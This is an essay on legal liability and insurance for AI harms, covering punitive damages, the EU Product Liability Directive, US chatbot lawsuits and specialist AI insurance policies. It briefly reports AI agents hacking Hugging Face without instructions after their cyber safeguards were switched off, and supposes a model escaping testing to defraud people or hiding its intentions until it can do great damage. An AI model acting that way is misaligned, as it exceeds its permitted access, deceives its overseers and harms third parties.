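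Suppose that the $100 billion firm's model also has a 1% chance of causing a related accident with $1 billion in harm, and that the safeguards halve this risk too. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident add only $5 million to what the firm saves by buying the safeguards, for a total of $55 million. To restore the incentive, the court has to add the part of the catastrophe that the firm would never pay for. This is $900 billion with a chance of 0.1%, or $900 million on average. Because the firm pays only if the smaller accident happens, the award must be

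$900 million ÷ 1% = $90 billion.

The firm then expects to pay $100 million for the catastrophe and $910 million for the smaller accident. The safeguards halve both amounts, saving the firm $505 million. They save society the same amount, so the firm buys them.

But the smaller accident now costs the firm $91 billion, almost everything it has. A firm worth less than about $55 billion would go bankrupt in either case and still decline the safeguards. The award also has to grow as the smaller accident becomes less likely. If the chance of that accident were 0.5%, the award would be $180 billion, more than this firm could pay. The proposal therefore extends liability to larger risks than ordinary damages can cover, but it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

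Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ).

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate. Cₚ is the victim's compensation, and Cₜ is the total harm that the developer could be expected to cause and pay for. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If the precautions halve both the injuries and the catastrophic risk, Eₚ is 1. If they halve the injuries but reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average Eₚ for all injuries. Eₚ and Eₐ are meant to stop a developer from saving money by preventing small, visible accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

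In the clinical trial, an award of $2 billion gives the right incentive only if the accident was certain to happen. If its probability was only 1%, the developer would expect to pay just $20 million, so the award would have to be 100 times as large. The formula accounts for this if Cₜ is the harm expected before release, which is how Weil defines it. But Weil also suggests estimating Cₜ from the harm that actually happened, which would make the award much too small.

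N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests using capability evaluations to determine whether a model could cause a particular catastrophe, and other tests to estimate how likely it is to do so. Neither kind of test can reliably distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk, yet that difference would change the award from $90 billion to $9 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did because the model has already failed in a revealing way. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a jury's poor estimate could bankrupt a company, whereas a regulator can begin with light duties when its estimate is poor.

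Weil also concedes that the method fails if developers don't expect smaller accidents to come first. There might be no warning before a single successful bioweapon attack, or from a model that hides its intentions until it can do great damage. For these cases, Weil would also require insurance that costs more for more dangerous models.

### Limits on punitive awards

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which a victim of an AI accident could seldom prove. State courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, as Weil proposes, but the US Constitution would still limit the size of awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely satisfy due process. The $90 billion award is 90 times the compensation, and the one in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times.

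If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, the $100 billion firm would pay at most $9 billion in punitive damages. The safeguards would then save it $100 million, a third of what they cost.

In 1993, however, the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award against an oil company that had caused only $19,000 in actual damage, partly because its scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil's awards would instead mostly reflect possible harm to people outside the case, and in 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring such people. A tax or a fine paid to the state might avoid this objection, though it would no longer be a tort remedy.

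### Harms that never lead to damages

Victims must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose criminals used one of three similar models to attack a bank, and nobody can tell which. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so none pays, and liability gives none of them a reason to improve. Some courts have instead made each company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentive, but not if courts base payments on market shares alone, because a developer with a safer model would then pay as much as an equally large competitor.

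Other harms are spread too thinly for most victims to sue alone. If ten million people each lose $50, the total is $500 million, but few of them would pay a lawyer unless they could sue together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, delayed harms also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. Some chains of cause and effect are too long for any court to assign liability. In Weil's example, a developer publishes a model, competitors learn from it, the leading company hurries to stay ahead, and that company's next model hurts someone. The first developer contributed to the injury but would not be liable for it.

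Misuse by customers is the most disputed case. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but not if a customer uses the model for fraud. Telephone companies don't compensate victims of telephone fraud, and Ball sees AI as a similarly general technology. Ball also warns that victims will sue the richest company involved rather than the most responsible one, and that only about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims. Ball would protect developers from misuse claims if they met safety standards set by private, government-licensed bodies.

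The comparison with telephones is weaker than it seems because a telephone company can't easily make its network refuse a fraudulent call, but a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can close a customer's account. If developers can easily prevent some misuse, it makes sense for them to pay when they don't. Ball's argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers can't take either step after release. Keeping a model closed would always have allowed more safeguards, so a negligence rule could in practice make open-weight developers strictly liable.

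Courts are also slow. Most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so judges may take many years to develop clear rules, while developers release new models every few months. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, not to past awards, and that a legislature can announce the rules before anyone is hurt. But victims, like regulators, can rarely collect from a foreign developer without local assets. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, and adds that governments are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to money.

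### Developers in a race

Even a developer that can pay in full may take too little care if caution helps its competitors. Suppose Weil's $90 billion award is in force, so the safeguards save the firm $505 million and cost $300 million. If installing them also delays the release, and the delay lets competitors win customers worth $400 million, the firm loses $195 million overall. Society loses much less from the delay, because most of the firm's lost profits go to competitors. Damages equal to the harm don't correct this. Applying the same liability to every competitor helps, since all of them then have reason to accept similar delays, but it doesn't cover those beyond the court's reach.

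Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considers the race between developers a bigger problem than insolvency. Many start-ups lose money and need rapid growth to keep their investors, so falling behind threatens them more immediately than a rare catastrophe does. Trout doubts, from intuition rather than data, that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

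Two mathematical models show how firms can keep racing to develop AI even when a disaster would ruin everyone. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both race. A slower pace is easier to sustain when the firms are more patient or the risk of disaster is higher. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms race even though they expect to lose money, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would destroy them anyway. Private liability can help by making unsafe release more expensive for the firm responsible, but it has little effect on a firm that expects the catastrophe to wipe out any assets a court could seize.

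### Evidence from other industries

The most relevant evidence comes from research on pollution, because its victims are usually strangers to the company, as most victims of an AI catastrophe would be. Trout cites two studies that support the judgment-proof theory. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in hazardous industries as liability for long-term harm grew, which suggests that businesses moved dangerous work to firms with few assets to lose. Boomhower (2019) found that after Texas required oil and gas producers to provide financial guarantees, some small producers, often with poor environmental records, left the market, and environmental outcomes improved.

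The evidence on product liability is mixed. Polinsky and Shavell (2009) reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no clear sign that lawsuits had made them safer. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate liability encouraged companies to develop new products, while very high liability discouraged it. Customers and regulators already push manufacturers to make products safe, so lawsuits may add little. The same is probably true of a chatbot that gives its users bad advice, since they can switch to another. Lawsuits may add more when hackers use a model to attack a hospital that never bought it, since the hospital can't put pressure on the developer by switching.

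The evidence on punitive damages is less encouraging for Weil's proposal. In 1998 Viscusi compared the few American states that did not allow punitive damages with the rest and found no sign that companies were safer in the states that allowed them. The comparison may miss an effect, because companies that operate nationwide face punitive damages in most states anyway. Ordinary punitive awards are also unpredictable, while Weil's would depend on a developer's estimated risk, an approach no court has yet tried.

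## Whom can people sue for harm done by AI, and where?

People can sue the developer of an AI model, the companies that build on it and sometimes its users. They can often collect only from those with assets in a country that will enforce the judgment. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats AI software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have not settled whether a model is a product, so victims there may have to prove negligence. Neither system works well against a foreign developer that gives away its model's weights.

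### AI as a product in the EU

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace rules from 1985. Each member state must write the directive into its national law. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims, mainly because it covers AI and other software and allows compensation for more kinds of harm, including psychological harm. It applies to software people use over the internet as well as software they install, so it covers models accessed through an API.

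Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of private data. If hackers use a defective model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient may have a claim under the directive, but the hospital can't use it to recover lost income.

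Article 9 lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. A patient's lawyer could do little with a million lines of raw test results, but the court can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence, the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or it obviously malfunctions in normal use. A breach of the AI Act might count as breaking such rules, though no court has decided this. Article 10 also provides a presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because the technology is complex, if they can show that a defect or causal link is likely.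 The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the presumptions easier to use, which may conflict with the directive.

The development risk defence matters most for frontier models. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could argue that no existing test would have found a dangerous ability, which is plausible when evaluators are running out of hard tests. States have some freedom to remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

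If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can also be liable if it doesn't tell the victim who supplied the product. A toaster has an importer because someone has to bring it into the EU, but a European customer can download software straight from a foreign developer, which leaves no importer to sue.

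### The December deadline

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still cover a model released by that date, even if it injures someone later, unless a court treats a subsequent update as a new product. It has never been clear whether the old rules cover software.

Many states were far from ready in August, when Reed Smith counted their progress:

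| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Transposed | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. In a state that misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay.

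### What the EU gave up

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law. A court could have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

Companies and victims of harms outside the product directive, such as discrimination, could also have used these rules. The hospital in the example therefore lost more than its patients did, because it must now prove both fault and causation with whatever evidence national procedure lets it obtain. The loss is limited for claims about frontier models, because the disclosure rule covered only systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a general-purpose model is not automatically one of them.

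### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important American ruling came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. He died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a chatbot app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaints concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology and taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. This reasoning could extend to any developer that works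 closely with the companies building on its model.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Conway was not ready to accept this, and Futurism reported that she wrote that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did dismiss a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia's lawsuit could continue. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning about products and speech. Other judges may follow the ruling but don't have to.

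The case also left open whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers. This 1996 law protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. A chatbot composes its own answers, which is a good reason to think the law doesn't protect its developer, but a developer might still invoke it when a model repeats text from a website.

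### Raine v. OpenAI and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim both strict product liability and negligence in their *First Amended Complaint*, so they could still win if the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

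OpenAI's main defense is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of use. The repeated advice is evidence that a safeguard worked, but the parents can also use it, because a jury may ask why OpenAI let the conversations continue if ChatGPT had responded to signs of danger that many times.

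In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that Raine and 11 similar cases against OpenAI be managed together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable, and none of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

Some lawsuits involve victims who never used ChatGPT. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let one such lawsuit continue alongside a related case in state court, though he ruled only on whether the federal case should wait. In another case, a widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. This case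 is closer to the misuse that worries governments, because another person's crime comes between the model and the injury. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, victims of AI-assisted hacking may face the same obstacle.

The dispute over whether AI is a product may matter less than it seems, because negligence claims may be possible either way. A California court ruled that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them go ahead. In March 2026 a jury in the state found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product*. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to avoid strict liability for AI if they see it as socially useful. He says negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

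State governments have an easier route than families because, to win a penalty under consumer protection law, they have to prove deceptive or unfair conduct, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under its consumer protection law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). At the maximum, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion. Eight more states sued in October, many with claims like those that states had brought against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

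### Lawsuits over autonomous agents

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July without any customer asking them to. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the attack. The lawsuit relies partly on a California law in force since January. The law bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

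LASST also has to explain why it can sue, since the agents hacked Hugging Face rather than LASST. It argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has a reasonable chance on this point. But the state's Unfair Competition Law doesn't let private claimants win damages. LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from letting its agents enter other people's computers without permission.

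Hugging Face would have a more direct claim, because California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system seek compensation. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI accessed the system "knowingly". The federal hacking law also requires intent, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether it can apply to a company whose agent acted without instructions. LASST argues that OpenAI employees knew about the access or deliberately ignored it, because they had switched off the agents' cyber safeguards. If a court finds only carelessness, negligence is the better claim.

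Two larger cases followed in November. Platkin LLP, acting for four nonprofits, asked for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. He wants civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

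That reply may hurt the industry in later cases. A negligent defendant pays only for harm it could have foreseen, and it is hard to call an escape unforeseeable once every large developer knows about the problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California already argues the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. All three cases are at an early stage.

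### Bills that widen or narrow liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design, inadequate warnings or an unreasonably dangerous system. Developers could not use their terms of service to take these rights away. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

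Some state proposals would go further. According to ZURB's *Your Agent Hacked a Company. Now Who Pays?*, California, New York and Rhode Island are moving towards a rule that makes an AI system's maker liable whenever a human would be liable for the same act. Under such a rule, victims of attacks like the one on Hugging Face would not have to prove negligence. So far, California has only barred one defence.

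Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) would shield them from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI in their work, if the developer publishes enough information about the model and its limits. This makes the professional responsible for checking the model's answers, but a doctor can't check everything. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, goes much further. A frontier developer would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore protect a developer that published its reports but negligently left out a worthwhile safeguard.

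OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. The two companies are less clearly divided on federal override, in which Congress would replace state AI laws with a national standard. OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 for protection from state rules on frontier models. That year, Anthropic's chief executive opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated this autumn would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

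Most American tort law is state law, so the wording of a federal override matters a great deal for victims. People can still sue for negligence if Congress overrides only state statutes written for AI, but overriding any state law that affects AI development might remove that right without replacing it. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed one such override in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that states must be able to use their existing laws against AI risks.

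### Protection in exchange for certification

Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, the government would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose one and submit to its oversight. If the body certified that the developer met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires, victims could no longer sue the developer in tort for its customers' misuse of its models.

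Ball wants the standards to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They might require the company to monitor for illegal requests, make its safeguards harder to bypass and let the government test models before release. Private bodies could update these requirements faster than a legislature. They could also pass safety information between competitors, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball would leave civil rights and consumer protection law in place, so Florida could still sue over deceptive claims about ChatGPT.

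Competition between private bodies is also the main danger, because developers might choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball includes safeguards against this. Under one of them, the government would withdraw a careless body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection. This might work, because it would give developers a reason to avoid lenient bodies.

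Misuse is also hard to define. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, and a certified developer might use the same argument to claim protection from lawsuits by parents like his. Offering protection in return for certification appeals only to developers that fear lawsuits. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims will want it, but a firm worth $10 million, or a foreign developer that no victim can reach through the courts, will not. Certification could therefore improve the practices of the largest companies without affecting those that liability already fails to deter.

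### One claim along the supply chain

Suppose a clinic in Cologne uses an app to calculate drug doses. A small Dutch company makes the app, which gets its answers from an American developer's model through an API and runs on a cloud provider's servers. In 2028 the app recommends ten times the right dose, a nurse follows it, and a patient suffers €300,000 in harm. The Dutch company can pay only €100,000. Assume that Germany has transposed the directive and that both the app and the model came out after the deadline.

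| Party | American model through an API | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch app company | Liable for a defective app; can pay €100,000 | Same |
| Model developer | Liable if the model is a defective component; patient can reach its assets | Possibly exempt; patient may be unable to collect |
| Host | Probably not liable for renting out computing | Probably not liable for offering the weights |
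| Clinic | Liable if it was negligent under German law | Same |

With the American model, the patient can sue the Dutch company in Cologne, and Dutch authorities will enforce a German judgment. She can also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a component and try to collect the missing €200,000 from it. The developer will probably argue that a general-purpose model is not defective just because it is bad at calculating doses, especially if its terms forbid medical use. That is a serious defence, and the patient may lose because of it even though she can sue the developer.

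If she wins money in a foreign court, California and most other American states will normally enforce the judgment, provided that the court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. She could also sue in the developer's home state, as a Canadian mother did over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*) and the parents of a Chinese woman did over her death from epilepsy (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An American judge can still decline a case that would be better heard in another country.

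The companies then divide the cost among themselves, mainly by contract. Suppose the Dutch company pays its €100,000 and tries to recover it from the American developer. If the API contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, say €5,000, the Dutch company bears the other €95,000, even though it could neither inspect nor change the model.

### Where a claim against a foreign open-weight developer fails

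Suppose the Dutch company downloaded its model from a Chinese developer and fine-tuned it. The patient's claim against the company is at least as strong as before, because the company controlled the model, but the missing €200,000 is much harder to recover.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid API may be acting commercially, but no court has decided this. Nor has any court decided whether open weights without the training code and data count as open-source. There is also no importer to sue, because the Dutch company downloaded the files directly from a hosting site. The site would be liable under the directive only in narrow cases, such as when it makes consumers believe it supplies the product itself.

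German courts can generally hear a claim about an injury that happened in Germany, so jurisdiction is not the biggest obstacle there. It could be in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a worker injured in New Jersey by a British manufacturer's machine could not sue the manufacturer in that state, because it had not aimed its business at New Jersey. A developer that puts a file online for the whole world could make the same argument about every state.

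The patient then has to serve the developer, which means delivering the court papers in a legally valid way. China does not accept foreign court papers by post, so they have to go through its authorities, which often takes many months. If the developer ignores the papers, the German court can rule without it.

A claimant who wins in court still has to get the judgment enforced. Neither China nor the United States applies the 2019 Hague convention under which the EU and other members enforce each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some foreign judgments where they expected the same treatment in return, but a claimant can't count on it. The patient has the best chance of collecting if the developer has property or paying customers in Europe, because a court there can seize the property or the money those customers owe. A developer that only gives away its model's weights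 may have no property or paying customers there.

The clinic has even fewer parties to sue if criminals download the model themselves and use it in the attack. No app company is involved, and the police may never identify the attackers. The clinic cannot claim under the product directive, and an injured patient would have to persuade a court that a model is defective because criminals can misuse it. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an American agent who can receive lawsuits before they offer their systems in the United States. Plaintiffs could then serve lawsuits on that agent, but a developer with no American business could ignore the requirement and any judgment against it.

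## Can insurance cover AI harms and make developers safer?

Insurance can pay for many ordinary AI accidents, such as a wrong drug dose from a medical app, and it gives companies some reason to prevent them. It can't pay for a catastrophe that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and the largest AI developers already struggle to buy enough insurance to cover their lawsuits. Researchers disagree about whether insurers could make these developers safer. Insurers did little to improve computer security but appear to have helped make nuclear power safer.

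### What an insurer adds to liability

A liability policy pays the damages a company owes to others, up to a fixed limit, in exchange for a yearly premium. Victims benefit most when the company cannot pay the damages itself, because insurers must by law hold reserves to pay claims.

Insurance also makes a company pay every year for a risk that might otherwise lead to a lawsuit only years later. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage. The insurer would pay out $100,000 a year on average, so it has to charge at least that. If better safeguards halve the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $50,000, and the company saves money every year, with or without an accident. The insurer can also require certain safeguards as a condition of coverage and send auditors to check that the company keeps using them. Because it handles claims from many companies, it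 can learn more about which precautions work than a company that sees only its own accidents.

Insurers can help create safety standards that become law. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most American states and cities have turned its model codes into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

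Insurance can also make companies less careful. A company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss. A second problem, adverse selection, arises because companies know more about their own risks than the insurer does. If half of an insurer's customers have a 0.5% chance of a $10 million loss and half have a 1.5% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone about $100,000. The safer companies, whose expected loss is only $50,000, may stop buying. The remaining customers cost the insurer an expected $150,000 each, so the premium has to rise.

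Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout argues that this is most likely where companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) again uses fire as its example. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer that covered most AI developers would similarly have a reason to pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund for its competitors' benefit. Trout's employer, the insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit if governments accepted this argument.

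### Many policies with one shared cause

Insurers can promise to pay far more than they own because their customers rarely all have accidents in the same year. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 policies of $10 million, each with a 1% yearly chance of a total loss. On average, it pays

1,000 × 1% × $10 million = $100 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is

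√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $10 million ≈ $31 million.

With $210 million available, the insurer could pay every claim in more than 999 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw in that model, which has a 1% chance each year of causing a total loss for all of them at once. The insurer's average payout is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation rises to about $995 million.

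The second insurer needs $10 billion available to pay claims, and investors want to be paid for leaving that money idle. If they want an extra 8% a year, this costs the insurer $800 million a year, and it has to charge about $900,000 for each policy. The first insurer would have to charge only about $117,000. Few companies would pay $900,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $10 million.

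Selling more policies helps the first insurer, because the ups and downs increasingly cancel out, but it makes the second insurer's worst year worse. Reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy from other companies, usually solves this problem for local disasters. A reinsurer can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, which have unrelated causes. But covering both places doesn't spread the risk of a flaw in an AI model that companies in both use.

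Real AI risks include both cases. A doctor who misreads one AI answer causes one loss, but a model that gives the same wrong answer in every hospital causes thousands. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

### The nine-criteria test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private companies can insure a risk. The criteria concern whether losses are random, how large and frequent they are, how much the insurer knows, whether customers can afford adequate premiums and limits, and whether the law and public policy allow the insurance.

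CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, applied the test to generative AI in October 2025. AI failed three criteria, had serious problems with five and passed one. Two of the failed criteria concerned the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information. CSIS describes the third as the frequency of losses in one place and as their average size in another.

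Either would be hard to estimate. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot gave wrong information, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. An insurer can't get a useful average from a few cases that differ by a factor of more than a million.

The lack of information is easier to fix, because insurers could ask for capability evaluations and inspect how a company uses its models, though at present they mostly don't. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, respondents said they based their answers on opinion more often than on data. Developers also keep some of the most dangerous models away from the public, which makes them harder for insurers to judge. Even with a good evaluation, an insurer wouldn't know how often a dangerous ability will lead to a claim.

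### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it. Insurers may have to pay for AI accidents under these policies even though they never charged for the risk, and they call this silent cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover, according to a July report by AIUC, several insurers, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

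Many insurers now want to end silent cover. More than 60 American insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and most used standard wording that became available in January 2026. The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. One of the broadest, from W.R. Berkley, would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could then lose its cover because a claimant's lawyer alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the accident.

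Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, has said it has no plans to. But the cover that companies can count on is already patchy. The Geneva Association compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked cover as available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a business needs only one policy that pays for a given risk. Injuries and physical damage from faulty AI were still insurable under product and general liability policies.

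When a policy excludes AI harms, the company still owes its victims the same amount but has to pay it alone, and if it can't, they aren't fully compensated. CSIS expects exclusions to slow the adoption of AI, since many businesses avoid activities they can't insure. That might prevent some accidents, but it would discourage careful and careless companies alike.

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey expect these worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They point out that cyber insurance also began with very limited policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That growth is a good reason to expect more insurance for ordinary AI accidents, but a weaker reason to expect cover for catastrophes, which cyber insurers still limit or exclude.

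### Specialist AI policies

Some insurers already sell policies written for AI.

| Insurer | What it covers | Reported limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | AI that performs worse than an agreed level | The insurer evaluates the system first |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false answers and breaches of regulations | $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents | $50 million per customer |
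| Testudo | Lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, infringement and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or run their own generative models |

Munich Re's policy avoids many legal arguments because it pays if the AI exceeds an error rate that the insurer and the customer agreed on. This works for a narrow task with frequent, checkable results, such as screening mortgage applications. It would not work for a rare disaster that has not yet happened, because nobody can measure its yearly rate.

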